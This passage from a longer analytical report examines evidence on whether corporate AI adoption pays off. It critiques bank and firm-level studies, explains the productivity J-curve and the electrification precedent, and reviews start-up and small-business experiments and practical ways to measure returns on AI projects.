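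The average return on equity in the sample is 10.8%, so a fall of 4.28 points would cut a typical bank's profit by about 40%. Kikuchi also estimates a fall of 0.46 points in return on assets, which would be about $27 million a year for the median bank, with $5.8 billion in assets. That would buy more than 70,000 office-assistant licences at $360 each, and a bank of that size probably employs fewer than 1,000 people. A few banks may have spent that much, but the typical adopter very probably did not.

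The measure of adoption makes the estimate even harder to believe. A bank counted as an adopter if its regulatory filings mentioned any term on a list that included "ChatGPT" but also "robo-advisor", "algorithmic trading" and "digital transformation". Even a bank that warned investors about the risks of ChatGPT could count as an adopter. Kikuchi reports similar results after excluding standard risk warnings, but a mention doesn't show how much the bank spent on AI.

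Another problem is that the comparison begins in the first quarter of 2023, when US banks were struggling with higher interest rates and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. If the ten adopters were more exposed to those pressures than the banks in the comparison, their profits would have fallen even if they had not adopted AI.

Kikuchi's own quarter-by-quarter results are also evidence against adoption having caused the loss. Adopters' profitability was already falling relative to other banks before they first mentioned AI, and it improved in the quarter when they did. Return on assets went from 0.10 points below the comparison to 0.30 points above it. If adoption had caused the loss, the fall should have come afterwards.

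The first method also has a data problem. The study lists 13,777 observations of return on equity, but the calculation uses 24,270, exactly 30 quarters for each of the 809 banks. More than two-fifths of the values therefore seem to have been filled in. Neither the 0.42-point advantage nor the 428-basis-point loss is a reliable estimate of how AI affects a bank's profits.

### Earlier AI and generative AI

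Most of these studies mix very different technologies. A retailer that used machine learning to forecast demand in 2019 and one that gave staff a chatbot in 2024 can both count as "adopters". The European survey's definition includes robotic process automation, software that repeats routine clicks and data entry. Babina's data end in 2024, before agents were common, so the extra point a year is mostly a finding about machine learning and the people who build it.

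Rice and Guerrini (2026) separate the two periods in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*. They used a language model to search earnings calls (where listed companies discuss their results) for statements that a company was using, testing or investing in AI. Their data cover 13,331 companies worldwide from 2010 to 2025. They counted a company as an adopter once it had made such statements in two successive quarters.

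Adopters were already larger and growing faster than other companies. Rice and Guerrini therefore paired each of 1,296 adopters with a company in the same sector that had never met the definition of an adopter and had similar size, margins, debt and growth over the previous two years. They then compared the adopters' growth with that of their matches over about three years after adoption.

| Adopters' yearly growth compared with similar companies | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
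|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.8 points | +0.7 points, could be chance |
| Employment | −0.3 points, could be chance | −0.7 points |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points, borderline |

Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, companies that took up AI fell behind similar companies in revenue and productivity. Afterwards the revenue gap closed, employment grew more slowly and productivity probably grew faster, although the productivity gain could be close to zero. This is the best evidence from company accounts that AI began to pay off more quickly once generative AI arrived.

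Talking about AI is an imperfect sign of using it. Many companies in the comparison group probably used AI after 2022 without mentioning it in two successive calls, which would make the measured difference smaller than the real one. A company may also start talking about AI just as it begins a wider cost-cutting programme, and pairing companies on past results cannot remove the effect of that programme. When Rice and Guerrini excluded US technology companies, the overall fall in revenue growth shrank and was no longer significant, so the early losses may be a poor guide to results at retailers or manufacturers.

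The studies also differ in whether they record when a firm started:

| Study | Years | Sign of AI use | Date of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 2019–2024 | Survey answer | Not recorded |
| Babina and colleagues | 2018–2024 | Growth in AI-skilled staff | No single date |
| Yu and colleagues | 2016–2025 | Score from annual reports | Year in which the score changes |
| Kikuchi | 2018–2025 | Keywords in filings | First mention from 2023 |
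| Rice and Guerrini | 2010–2025 | Statements on earnings calls | Second of two successive quarters with such statements |

### Early against late

To test whether adopting AI early improves performance, a researcher has to compare early adopters with later ones. Suppose firm A adopted AI in 2018, firm B in 2023 and firm C never. A study that compares A and B with C in 2025 can find a large return to AI even if B has fully caught up with A.

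Early and late adopters are hard to compare because, in any one year, a firm's starting date determines how much experience it has. Suppose firm A adopted AI in 2018 and firm B in 2023. In 2025 A has seven years of experience and B has two, but A also started with worse technology. A could be ahead because it has learned more, or behind because it is stuck with an old system. A researcher can address this by comparing each firm's first three years, or by following both firms for long enough to see whether the gap closes.

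Rice and Guerrini come close to making the first comparison, and their results favour waiting. A company that lost 1.4 percentage points of growth in revenue per employee each year for three years would end up about 4% behind. Companies that started after ChatGPT's release seem to have avoided this loss. But Rice and Guerrini split the data by calendar date, so the later period also includes some companies that adopted as early as the end of 2019 and were in their third year.

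The comparison also stops about three years after adoption, so it would miss a company that started in 2016, made up its losses by 2021 and was well ahead by 2025.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied US factories' use of industrial AI, such as cameras that check products for defects. It used two Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers, for 2017 and 2021, and company data up to 2022. At first, factories that used more AI were less productive than similar ones, by about 1.3% for each standard deviation of AI use. Over the following years, early adopters grew faster on average. Among younger factories, each standard deviation of AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021.

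These results favour starting early, with two reservations. McElheran and colleagues don't know which year each factory adopted AI, so they cannot say when the early losses turned into gains. The growth figures also cover only businesses that survived. If eight of ten equal-sized early adopters increased their output by 5% and two closed, the survivors' average growth would be 5%, but the ten together would produce 16% less than before. The true effect depends on how many closed because of AI, which the survivors' average growth doesn't show.

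Neither study shows whether a firm that starts using generative AI in 2026 will do better than one that starts in 2028. Industrial AI in 2017 required cameras, sensors and changes to production lines, so its early losses are a poor guide to the cost of an office assistant. The later gains are also a poor guide, because a rival can now buy much of what early users had to build.

### The pace of adoption

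How fast a firm adopts AI is distinct from when it starts. He and Li (2026), in *“First-mover” or “Fast-follower”?*, studied pace directly, using Chinese listed companies from 2000 to 2023. They measured competitive advantage by return on investment and the Lerner index, both adjusted for industry. The Lerner index is price minus the cost of producing one more unit, divided by price, so a company that sells a product for $100 and could make another for $80 has an index of 0.2.

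They found an inverted U. Companies that adopted AI faster had a greater advantage up to a point, and beyond that point a smaller one. The simplest formula with this shape is:

advantage = a × pace − b × pace²

The advantage is greatest when pace equals a ÷ (2b). If a is 6 and b is 1, the best pace is 3, which gives an advantage of 9. A pace of 1 or 5 gives an advantage of 5, so a company can lose as much by moving too slowly as by moving too fast. These numbers are invented, and the best pace may differ greatly between industries and decades.

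He and Li attribute the shape to the advantages and disadvantages of moving first. The same pattern could arise if, for example, companies that are losing ground rush into AI to save themselves, since they would then have both a fast pace and weak results. The study compares each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies but not a decline that begins just before the rush. Most of its data come from before ChatGPT, so the finding is mainly about earlier forms of AI.

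The curve was flatter at companies with more IT experts among their top executives or more digital assets to support AI, so adopting too slowly or too quickly did them less harm. The best pace was slower for companies that used AI more intensively, and going faster than that reduced their advantage. If the same holds for generative AI, a firm deploying it across the whole business has more reason to slow down than one trying it in a few departments.

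## Could the returns be real but delayed?

Studies of company accounts usually follow adopters for only a few years. A firm partway through a large AI project can look worse than its competitors because the project is failing, or because it is still paying for changes that will earn money later. People who expect large gains from AI often give the second explanation. Messer (2026) argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the productivity data won't show the AI boom until companies stop cutting costs and start building.

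### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) provides the theory behind this argument. A company's accounts record a machine it buys as an asset, but when its staff spend months cleaning data, learning a new tool and rearranging their work, the accounts mostly record wages. The company has built something valuable, but its accounts show the same wage bill and lower sales.

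Suppose a firm sells 100 a year. For two years it diverts effort worth 5 a year to redesigning its work around AI, so the same staff sell only 95. From then on, the firm sells 108 a year if the redesign works and 100 if it fails.

| Year | Sales if it works | Sales if it fails | Total gain so far if it works | Total gain so far if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | 95 | 95 | −10 | −10 |
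| 3 | 108 | 100 | −2 | −10 |
| 4 | 108 | 100 | +6 | −10 |

If the redesign works, the firm really produces 100 in each of the first two years, 95 in sales and 5 in better ways of working. Measured productivity falls by 5% although nobody is working less well. In the third year it jumps by 14%, which overstates the improvement because the firm is now using an asset that its accounts leave out. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

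Across an economy, the effect on growth depends on whether this hidden investment is rising. If staff time spent on redesign goes from 1% to 2% of all hours, measured productivity grows about one percentage point less that year. If it stays at 2% the next year, redesign no longer reduces growth. So the J-curve can explain disappointing growth only while firms keep increasing the share of time they spend on redesign.

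Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the theory to computer hardware and software in the US. Once they counted the hidden investment, total factor productivity (TFP) at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure. They inferred the size of that investment partly from share prices, which also reflect market power and investors' optimism, so the estimate may be too high. The gap also built up over decades of ordinary computing, so it is weak evidence of how long AI's returns will take to appear.

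### Electricity and computers

The economic historian Paul David described the best-known precedent for delayed returns in 1990. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in US factories around 1900 and about half by 1920, but manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s. Many owners had at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

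In a 2003 study of 527 large US firms between 1987 and 1994, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that, over a single year, investment in computers added about as much to output as it cost. Over five to seven years, it added up to five times as much.

These precedents show that a long delay is possible, but people chose them knowing how they turned out. Kmart also began its technology programme with heavy spending and few results, and the company never recovered.

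The history of electrification also supports early adoption less than it may seem to. An owner who installed one large motor in 1900 still had to rebuild the factory to get the gains of the 1920s, while an owner who waited could build a suitable factory the first time. Starting early was worth more if the first owner used those twenty years to learn how to rebuild.

### Factories that used AI before ChatGPT

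McElheran and colleagues come closest to testing the J-curve for AI itself. Their main data come from a 2021 Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 US factories. On average, these factories had 170 employees and were 29 years old. Plant managers reported how much they relied on AI in six functions, such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and whether they used particular technologies, such as machine vision. About 23% of US factories used some AI, but on average it covered only about 8% of production.

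The researchers combined the answers into an index and used three methods to estimate the effect of raising it by one standard deviation. The estimated losses differed greatly between methods.

One method compared factories with similar size, industry, equipment, staff education, management and other digital tools. This gave the 1.3% productivity loss.

Another study followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. The researchers assume that almost none of them used AI in 2012. The study compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as a strong brand. Firms that took up more AI ended up about 1.9% less productive than they would otherwise have been.

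The third method put the loss at 44%. For this, the researchers needed something that affected how much AI a factory used but not how well it was run. They chose the managers' answers about what had prevented or delayed AI. Factories whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their labour productivity was about 6.4% lower. If AI caused the whole difference, the effect of one full standard deviation is:

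−0.064 ÷ 0.083 = −0.77

Converted from logarithms, the estimate is a fall of about 54% in labour productivity, or 44% in total factor productivity (TFP), which also accounts for the factories' equipment. An earlier draft by McElheran and colleagues reported a loss of around 60 points, which is probably the same TFP estimate before conversion.

The weakness of this method is that dividing by 0.083 multiplies any other difference between the two groups by twelve. The managers' answers add up to about 100%, so each manager apparently named one main barrier. The most common barriers were cost (43%) and having no use for AI (28%). Managers of factories that are short of money are more likely to name cost, and those factories may be less productive whether or not they use AI.

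McElheran and colleagues tested for this kind of problem by looking at single-factory firms and at workshops that make small custom orders, where expertise made no difference to AI use. Productivity didn't differ significantly there either. This is reassuring, but small workshops may not resemble the larger factories behind the 44%.

Even if the 44% loss is right, it applies to only about 3% of factories, those where having the expertise determined whether they adopted AI. These factories tended to belong to larger companies but to have few of the digital records that AI needs. Factories whose managers said AI was already in wide use showed no detectable loss. A loss of 1% to 3% is more believable for a typical adopter.

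### Which factories lost most, and did they recover?

The J-curve described by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson results partly from how productivity is measured. But McElheran and colleagues also found signs of real disruption in factories that adopted AI, which accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff.

Factories at least 25 years old bore most of the loss, and younger ones had no clear loss. Older factories also gave up some well-tested management habits, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure those workers knew the production targets. The researchers attribute about half of the older factories' loss to this. For example, workers on an assembly line might note faults on a whiteboard that engineers read every day. If managers replace the whiteboard with a monitoring system that can't yet recognise those faults, the factory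 will miss some of them for a while.

For whole firms, the results from 2012 to 2017 imply a simple relationship with age:

effect on productivity = 0.079 − 0.031 × ln(age in years)

A similar formula describes the firms' growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. The table applies both formulas to a firm whose AI use is one standard deviation higher.

| Firm's age | Effect on productivity by 2017 | Extra growth, 2017–2021 |
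|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 10 years | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0.0% |

Only the 25-year-old firm follows a J-curve, losing at first and gaining later. The two younger firms gain from the start, and the 50-year-old firm loses and doesn't recover. The study reports a gain of about 2% for younger businesses, which is what the formula gives for a firm in its first year or so.

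The recovery is also small. The 25-year-old firm regains about a sixth of its loss in four years, though this figure is rough because McElheran and colleagues measured the dip and the recovery slightly differently. The growth figures cover only firms that survived, and McElheran and colleagues think they are probably too high, because stronger firms were more likely to adopt. The upturn may have only just begun by 2021, or it may never make up for the dip, and the data can't show which.

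An average firm lost about 2.5% of its productivity by 2017, but one that put much more emphasis on new products and markets lost about 1%. An emphasis on low prices did not reduce the loss. Factories without AI were also more productive when other factories in the same company used it, so a company that judged AI only by results at the factory that installed it could miss part of the return.

All of this concerns industrial AI from before ChatGPT. The dip from an office assistant should be smaller, and Rice and Guerrini's results for companies that adopted AI after ChatGPT's release are consistent with this.

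### What national statistics show

Official US productivity growth is fairly strong, but it should be weak if AI had put the whole economy into a dip. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in output per hour at 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, for businesses outside farming. The first estimate, in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was lower. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and an average of 2.2% a year since 1947.

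A single quarter is a poor guide to productivity growth. The bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.6%, then revised it to 4.9%. In the first quarter, the rate was only 0.3% (Quartz, 2026). Manufacturing has done much worse than the rest of the economy, with output per hour down 0.1% over the year.

AI has probably contributed only a small part of the extra productivity growth since 2019. Output per hour has grown 2.3% a year for almost seven years instead of 1.5%, which makes it about 5% higher. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI may have added about 0.5 points in total since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That would be about a tenth of the extra growth.

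Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, similarly conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They did most of the work in June, before the strong third quarter.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, found no sign of an AI effect. He told the same Yicai reporter that TFP did not drive growth in 2024 and 2025, and that it had fallen in 2026. But he was speaking in July, when the latest official figures covered only the weak first quarter.

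The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, even though its effect on productivity isn't clear in aggregate data.

Some much larger figures measure AI's contribution to economic growth, which includes spending on data centres. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports that AI-related developments may be driving about a third of US growth. Building a data centre adds to economic output even if nobody who later uses it becomes more productive. Furman also thinks AI still affects the US economy mainly through this kind of demand.

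### A low forecast and a high one

Forecasts of the eventual gain vary enormously, even between economists using the same method. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use this formula:

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

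Acemoglu estimated that over ten years AI would affect 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their value, and cut their cost by 14.4% on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel chose higher values, and their middle estimate was 0.68 points a year, about ten times as much. AI would have to cut costs by, say, 23% on 30% of tasks to produce a gain of that size.

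Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. His cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots, and coding agents now do work that those chatbots could not. If Furman is right about the 0.5 points, the gain so far is already close to Acemoglu's total for the decade, though Furman's figure is for labour productivity, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. Aghion and Bunel's forecast depends on AI affecting a large part of the economy, but most firms still use it lightly.

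The formula counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products, which may take longest to arrive. Furman expects labour productivity to grow by about 2.5% a year, not the 10% some in Silicon Valley hope for.

### How to tell delay from failure

Critics object that managers can use the J-curve to excuse any failure, because they can always say that a money-losing AI project is still in the dip. Messer's prediction is also consistent with flat productivity for as long as companies keep cutting costs. In the example of the firm that diverts effort to redesign, sales are 95 in both of the first two years whether or not the redesign will work, so sales figures alone can't settle the argument during those years.

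But the theory is testable, because it predicts a delayed gain only for firms that are investing in some hidden asset. A company that bought chatbot licences and changed nothing else has no such asset. This probably describes many firms that report no return, since most companies in Deloitte's January survey had not redesigned jobs, and the median US firm spent very little on AI in 2025.

Furman divides firms in a similar way. Some have lost productivity because they hired many people to work out how to use AI, most haven't yet used it on a large scale, and perhaps a tenth have found out how to use it and gained a lot. Only the first group is in a productivity dip.

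If returns are delayed, they should grow with the years since adoption, so a firm that adopted AI in 2023 should gain more from it in 2026 than it did in 2024. Babina found that productivity gains build up over several years, which fits this prediction, but her data mostly concern companies that hired AI specialists.

A firm can test whether investment explains a fall in its sales by recording how much staff time goes into training, data and redesign. If sales fall from 100 to 95 and the records show staff time worth 5, investment could explain the whole fall. If sales fall to 90 with the same staff time, something else is also reducing them. The records don't show whether the redesign was any good, though.

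That is why a firm also needs to set a date by which the dip should end. The firm in the example expected to sell 108 from its third year. If it is still selling 100 in its fourth year and its staff have stopped working on the redesign, the investment has failed.

AI changes so quickly that some firms may never stop redesigning their work. Such a firm could spend effort worth 5 on redesign every year, but by the third year it should be selling 103, because the earlier redesign adds 8. If it is still selling 95, the gains from one redesign do not cover the effort spent on the next.

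## What do organisations that profit from AI do differently?

Redesign helps only if a firm picks the right work to redesign, and firms often don't know which work that is. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) call this the mapping problem, the difficulty of finding where and how AI creates value in a firm's production. Their experiment randomly chose which of 515 start-ups got help with this problem, which makes it the strongest evidence so far on what helps whole firms.

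### An experiment on 515 start-ups

The start-ups had joined an online programme that the business school INSEAD ran in late 2025. Their median team had four people, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. Each start-up received about $25,000 in AI credits and three hours of technical training a week. The main difference was in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop, where 260 firms studied standard topics such as how to define their ideal customer, while the other 255 studied how companies had reorganised their work around AI.

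FazeShift, for example, automates the collection of unpaid bills. The usual process has eight steps, in which clerks copy information from one program to the next. Making one clerk faster would leave the others as slow as before, so FazeShift automated the whole sequence and left people to handle the exceptions.

| Outcome | Firms shown the examples, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 against 6.1 (+44%) |
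| Tasks completed | +12% |
| Likelihood of winning paying customers | +18% (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | −39.5% (about $220,000) |
| Demand for staff | No change |

The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy. Nearly all the extra tasks were internal, such as building prototypes and financial models, and the firms did no more selling than the others.

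Both groups had the same AI, so the experiment measured the value of knowing where to use it. It doesn't show whether a firm should buy AI in the first place. The researchers conclude that AI improves firm performance, but that follows only if the workshops raised revenue by leading founders to use more AI.

Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* reports an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This is not separate evidence, because the estimate divides the same revenue gap among the extra uses (2.7 extra uses at 26% each multiply revenue by about 1.9). It also assumes that the workshops had no other effect. One of the examples, the software-testing company Ranger, makes that doubtful. Ranger sold its service from the first day, did the work by hand, and only later automated it and looked for investors. A founder who copied Ranger would earn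 revenue sooner and ask for less capital, even without using any more AI.

### How solid is the revenue figure?

Founders reported their progress in weekly surveys. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the plan that the researchers registered when the programme began, lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes are the number of AI uses, an index of progress and whether the firm was still operating six months after the programme. The paper on the results came out in March 2026, too early to report on survival. Founders estimated the capital and staff they would need, so "no change" in staffing describes their hiring plans.

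Revenue gains were largest among the top 10% of firms, so a few firms can account for most of the average gain. In an invented example, the treated and control groups have 100 firms each, and 90 firms in each group sell $1,000 each. The other ten sell $20,000 each in the control group and $46,000 each in the treated group. Average revenue is 1.9 times as high in the treated group, although 90 of its 100 firms gained nothing.

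The real gains were probably less lopsided than that, but another result in the paper also suggests they were uneven. In *The Mapping Problem*, the blogger thinkingaides notes a chart showing that 46.6% of treated firms had revenue, against 48.1% of the others. These figures are probably from the end of the programme, because only about a third of the firms had revenue at the start. If so, the workshops did not help more firms to start earning, but helped some that were already earning, or about to, to earn much more.

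The sums were also small. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* describes a successful start-up that used AI to prepare bids and went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue and four paying customers. As thinkingaides points out, the study didn't measure the quality of the work or count errors. One founder saved money by replacing a part-time designer with AI, but the saving may not last if a customer notices a mistake that a designer would have caught.

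### Would it work in a large, old firm?

Nordqvist (2026), in *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*, warns against treating the result as a forecast for established businesses. A team of four can change how it works over a weekend, while a bank has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and persuade managers whose departments may shrink. Established businesses can lose a lot in making such changes. In the US manufacturing data, older factories lost the most from industrial AI.

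Larger companies seem to have a mapping problem, though. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both tools made coding more productive, but output of finished software rose by less. With agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. These firms had found an obvious use for AI, but the next slow step in the process then held them back. Nobody has yet tested whether workshops like INSEAD's would help them.

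An established business can also gain where AI deals directly with customers and little else has to change. This may be why AI features raised sales in the field experiments at an online retailer.

Building an organisation around AI from the start may be easier than reorganising an existing one. *AI-Native Firms*, a study of recent US start-ups, reports that those built around AI have 25% fewer staff than others of the same age and industry, and proportionally fewer managers, but similar valuations. Valuations depend partly on investors' hopes, so they are weaker evidence than revenue would be.

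### Advice that helped some owners and hurt others

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as fast-food stalls and poultry farms. It tested advice from an AI rather than examples from other firms. A randomly chosen group could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp. The rest received a training guide, which almost nobody used. The researchers then surveyed all the owners about their revenue and profit four times over two months.

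The AI assistant had no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been performing above the median before the experiment did about 15% better with it, while the others did about 8% worse. The researchers planned this comparison in advance rather than finding it by searching the data for differences.

Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions, got similar advice and were about equally likely to act on it, but they differed in which of the nearly two dozen suggestions they followed. Weaker owners tended to choose generic ones, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger owners found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

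A generic suggestion can do harm. Suppose a shop sells 100 items a day at $1.00 each and buys them for $0.80 each, so it earns $20 a day. If it follows a suggestion to cut the price by 10%, it has to sell 200 items a day to earn the same.

In the start-up experiment, by contrast, firms that started further ahead didn't gain more. This may be because INSEAD had already selected its firms, or because its workshops taught founders to judge where AI fits, which the weaker Kenyan owners had to do alone. The Kenyan assistant also ran on a 2023 model. A newer one would probably give better advice, but owners would still have to choose among its suggestions.

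### Spending on training and software

In a non-experimental study of European firms, Aldasoro and colleagues tested whether the gain in sales per employee from AI, which averaged about 4%, depended on what else the firms spent money on. They measured each kind of spending in the last financial year as a percentage of the firm's total assets.

| One extra percentage point spent on | Change in the effect of AI on sales per employee |
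|---|---|
| Training | +5.9 points |
| Software, data and IT | +2.4 points |
| Organisation and business processes | +1.2 points, could be chance |
| Buildings | +0.7 points |
| Machinery | 0.0 points, could be chance |
| Research and development | −0.5 points, could be chance |

For a firm with 100 staff and €10 million in assets, spending 1% of assets on training would mean €100,000, or €1,000 per employee. On these estimates, AI would raise such a firm's sales per employee by about 3.5% if it spent nothing on training and by about 9.4% if it spent €100,000. The difference of about 5.9 points is uncertain, with a plausible range from about 1 to 11 points. Training may also not cause all of this gain, because firms choose how much to train their staff, and those with good managers or money to spare may both train more and use AI better.

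The weak result for reorganisation does not necessarily contradict the start-up experiment. The data are consistent with an effect of up to 3.6 points, which would be larger than the estimate for software. And because redesign mostly takes staff time, a company could rebuild its whole claims process and report almost no spending on reorganisation.

### McKinsey's high performers

Consultants often study successful companies to find out what they do differently. Tinkoff and colleagues call the 6% of their respondents who reported a large effect on profit, roughly 100 people, "high performers". According to McKinsey, these respondents' organisations pursue growth or innovation as well as efficiency, fundamentally redesign workflows and have committed leaders.

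Redesigning work may be good advice, but studying a group of companies chosen for their success can't establish what caused it. Well-managed companies may be more likely both to redesign work and to profit from AI for other reasons. Redesign would then be more common among companies that profit from AI, even if it had no effect on profit.

| Companies | Number | Redesigned work | High performers | High performers that redesigned work |
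|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well managed | 200 | 160 | 40 | 32 |
| Ordinary | 800 | 160 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 320 | 60 | 36 |

In this example, 60% of high performers redesigned work, compared with 30% of the other companies. A survey would make redesign look like the reason for the high performers' success, although it made no difference to any company.

A manager considering redesign also needs to know how often it works, which studying high performers doesn't show. In the example, 36 of the 320 companies that redesigned work became high performers, so 89% did not. The real figure could be higher or lower.

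Self-reporting is another problem, because an executive who led a large redesign has a reason to credit AI for a good year, and that credit helps the company qualify as a high performer. The start-up experiment is better evidence for the same advice, because chance rather than good management decided who saw the examples.

### New products or less labour?

Schatsky argues that firms focus too much on saving labour and should aim more at growth and new products. He interviewed 30 executives about 22 uses of generative AI that they thought had helped their business. Of the 22 uses, 91% reduced the labour a task needed, 64% shortened a process and 41% improved quality.

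The claim that companies gain more from using AI to grow than to cut costs is based mainly on older research. A 2024 study by Babina and co-authors, covering about 2,000 companies from 2010 to 2018, linked investment in AI to higher sales and employment, apparently because the companies offered more products. A 2012 study found that companies made more profit when they used IT to raise revenue than when they used it to cut costs.

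One of his examples shows why saving labour may not be enough. Aprio, an accountancy and consulting firm, is investing $300 million in AI over five years and says this frees about 20,000 additional hours every four months. If each gain lasts, so that Aprio frees 20,000 hours in the first four months, 40,000 in the next and so on, the total after five years is 2.4 million hours. The investment then works out at $125 for each hour freed, more than most accountants earn. The programme makes sense mainly if Aprio can sell the extra capacity to clients, as it intends to.

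Competition strengthens the argument, because a firm can keep its prices up for a while if it sells a product that rivals lack, but not if it only saves labour in a way that every firm can.

Schatsky's interviews can't test his claim, because he found the executives through his professional network, chose successful uses and did not ask about costs or revenue. The start-up experiment gives the claim some support, since the extra uses were concentrated in product development and strategy. But start-ups exist to build new products, so the result may not apply to established firms. Nielsen adds that redesign pays most where a firm has more demand than it can serve. A firm that struggles to find customers gains little from faster production, and cutting costs may be its safer choice.

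### Measuring returns in practice

Savings are easier to count than growth, so finance departments tend to favour projects that cut labour. A firm can partly correct this bias by measuring projects properly, in four steps.

The first practice is to record a baseline before launch. Suppose a company's staff take 6 minutes to process an invoice by hand, at $40 an hour, so each invoice costs $4.00. Without a record of this, the company would have to estimate the time saved from people's memories, which are often wrong.

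The second practice is to calculate the cost per finished task. For example, a supplier may quote a company $0.30 per invoice, but staff also spend a minute checking each one and redo the 15% that the AI gets wrong. If the company handles 10,000 invoices a month, pays $2,000 a month for upkeep and spreads a $60,000 set-up cost over two years, upkeep and set-up add another $0.45 per invoice.

| Cost | Per finished invoice |
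|---|---|
| AI supplier's charge | $0.30 |
| Checking | $0.67 |
| Redoing failures by hand | $0.60 |
| Upkeep | $0.20 |
| Set-up | $0.25 |
| Total | $2.02 |

Third, the company needs a comparison group. Suppose a second team works without AI, and its cost per invoice falls from $4.00 to $3.60 over the same months because suppliers started sending simpler invoices. AI then saves $1.58 per invoice, instead of the $1.98 the company would calculate from the baseline alone. Nordqvist similarly advises companies to compare a workflow's full cost, including supervision, with a suitable alternative.

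The fourth step is to set a date for ending the project and the result that would justify continuing it. The company might decide in advance to stop after six months unless the cost per invoice is below $2.50.

A comparison group works well for large gains and badly for small ones. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

people per group = 16 × (variation in output between people ÷ expected gain)²

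If people's output typically varies by 25%, a firm needs 25 people in each group to detect a gain of 20%, but 400 to detect a gain of 5%. If output before launch explains half of the variation between people, adjusting for it halves those numbers. A firm with 30 staff still can't verify a 5% gain from a chatbot, and it probably shouldn't try when the chatbot costs a few hundred dollars a year per person. Strict measurement is more useful before a company commits to an expensive system.

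### Does discipline slow adoption?

Firms that measure more don't seem to adopt AI less, even though careful measurement takes time and a team in the comparison group has to work without the tool. In the data that Aldasoro and colleagues used, European firms that formally tracked their performance against targets were 11 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms of similar size and age in the same country, sector and year. In the US the gap was 12 points. Good managers may be the reason firms both track performance and adopt AI, and tracking a company's performance is less demanding than setting a target for every AI project.

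A stronger objection is that strict early targets end projects that are valuable mainly for what the firm learns from them. Nielsen says that large technology projects usually take 12 to 18 months to show results. Early targets would be especially harmful if a few projects produce most of the gains, as a few start-ups apparently did in the experiment.

Stopping projects early also frees money for more attempts. Suppose a company has $500,000, each project costs $50,000 to complete and one in ten is a great success. If the company completes every project it starts, it can afford ten and expects one great success. Alternatively, it can start 20 projects, spend $15,000 on each, and complete the five that look best for another $35,000 each. That costs $475,000, and the company would expect two of the 20 to be great successes if completed.

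The second plan is better only if the early test keeps more than half of the eventual successes. A test based on profit after three months would probably reject too many of them, since projects that require redesign lose money at first. The company could instead check whether the AI handles the difficult cases, whether staff still use it after the first month and whether the cost per finished task is falling, all of which can happen before a project earns anything.

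## What does moving fast cost when it goes wrong?

A company can plan for the loss from a failing project by choosing in advance when to stop it. Many companies that rushed into AI in 2025 and 2026 faced unplanned costs. Some spent a year's budget in a few months, and others cut jobs that they soon had to restore.

### Bills that rise as prices fall

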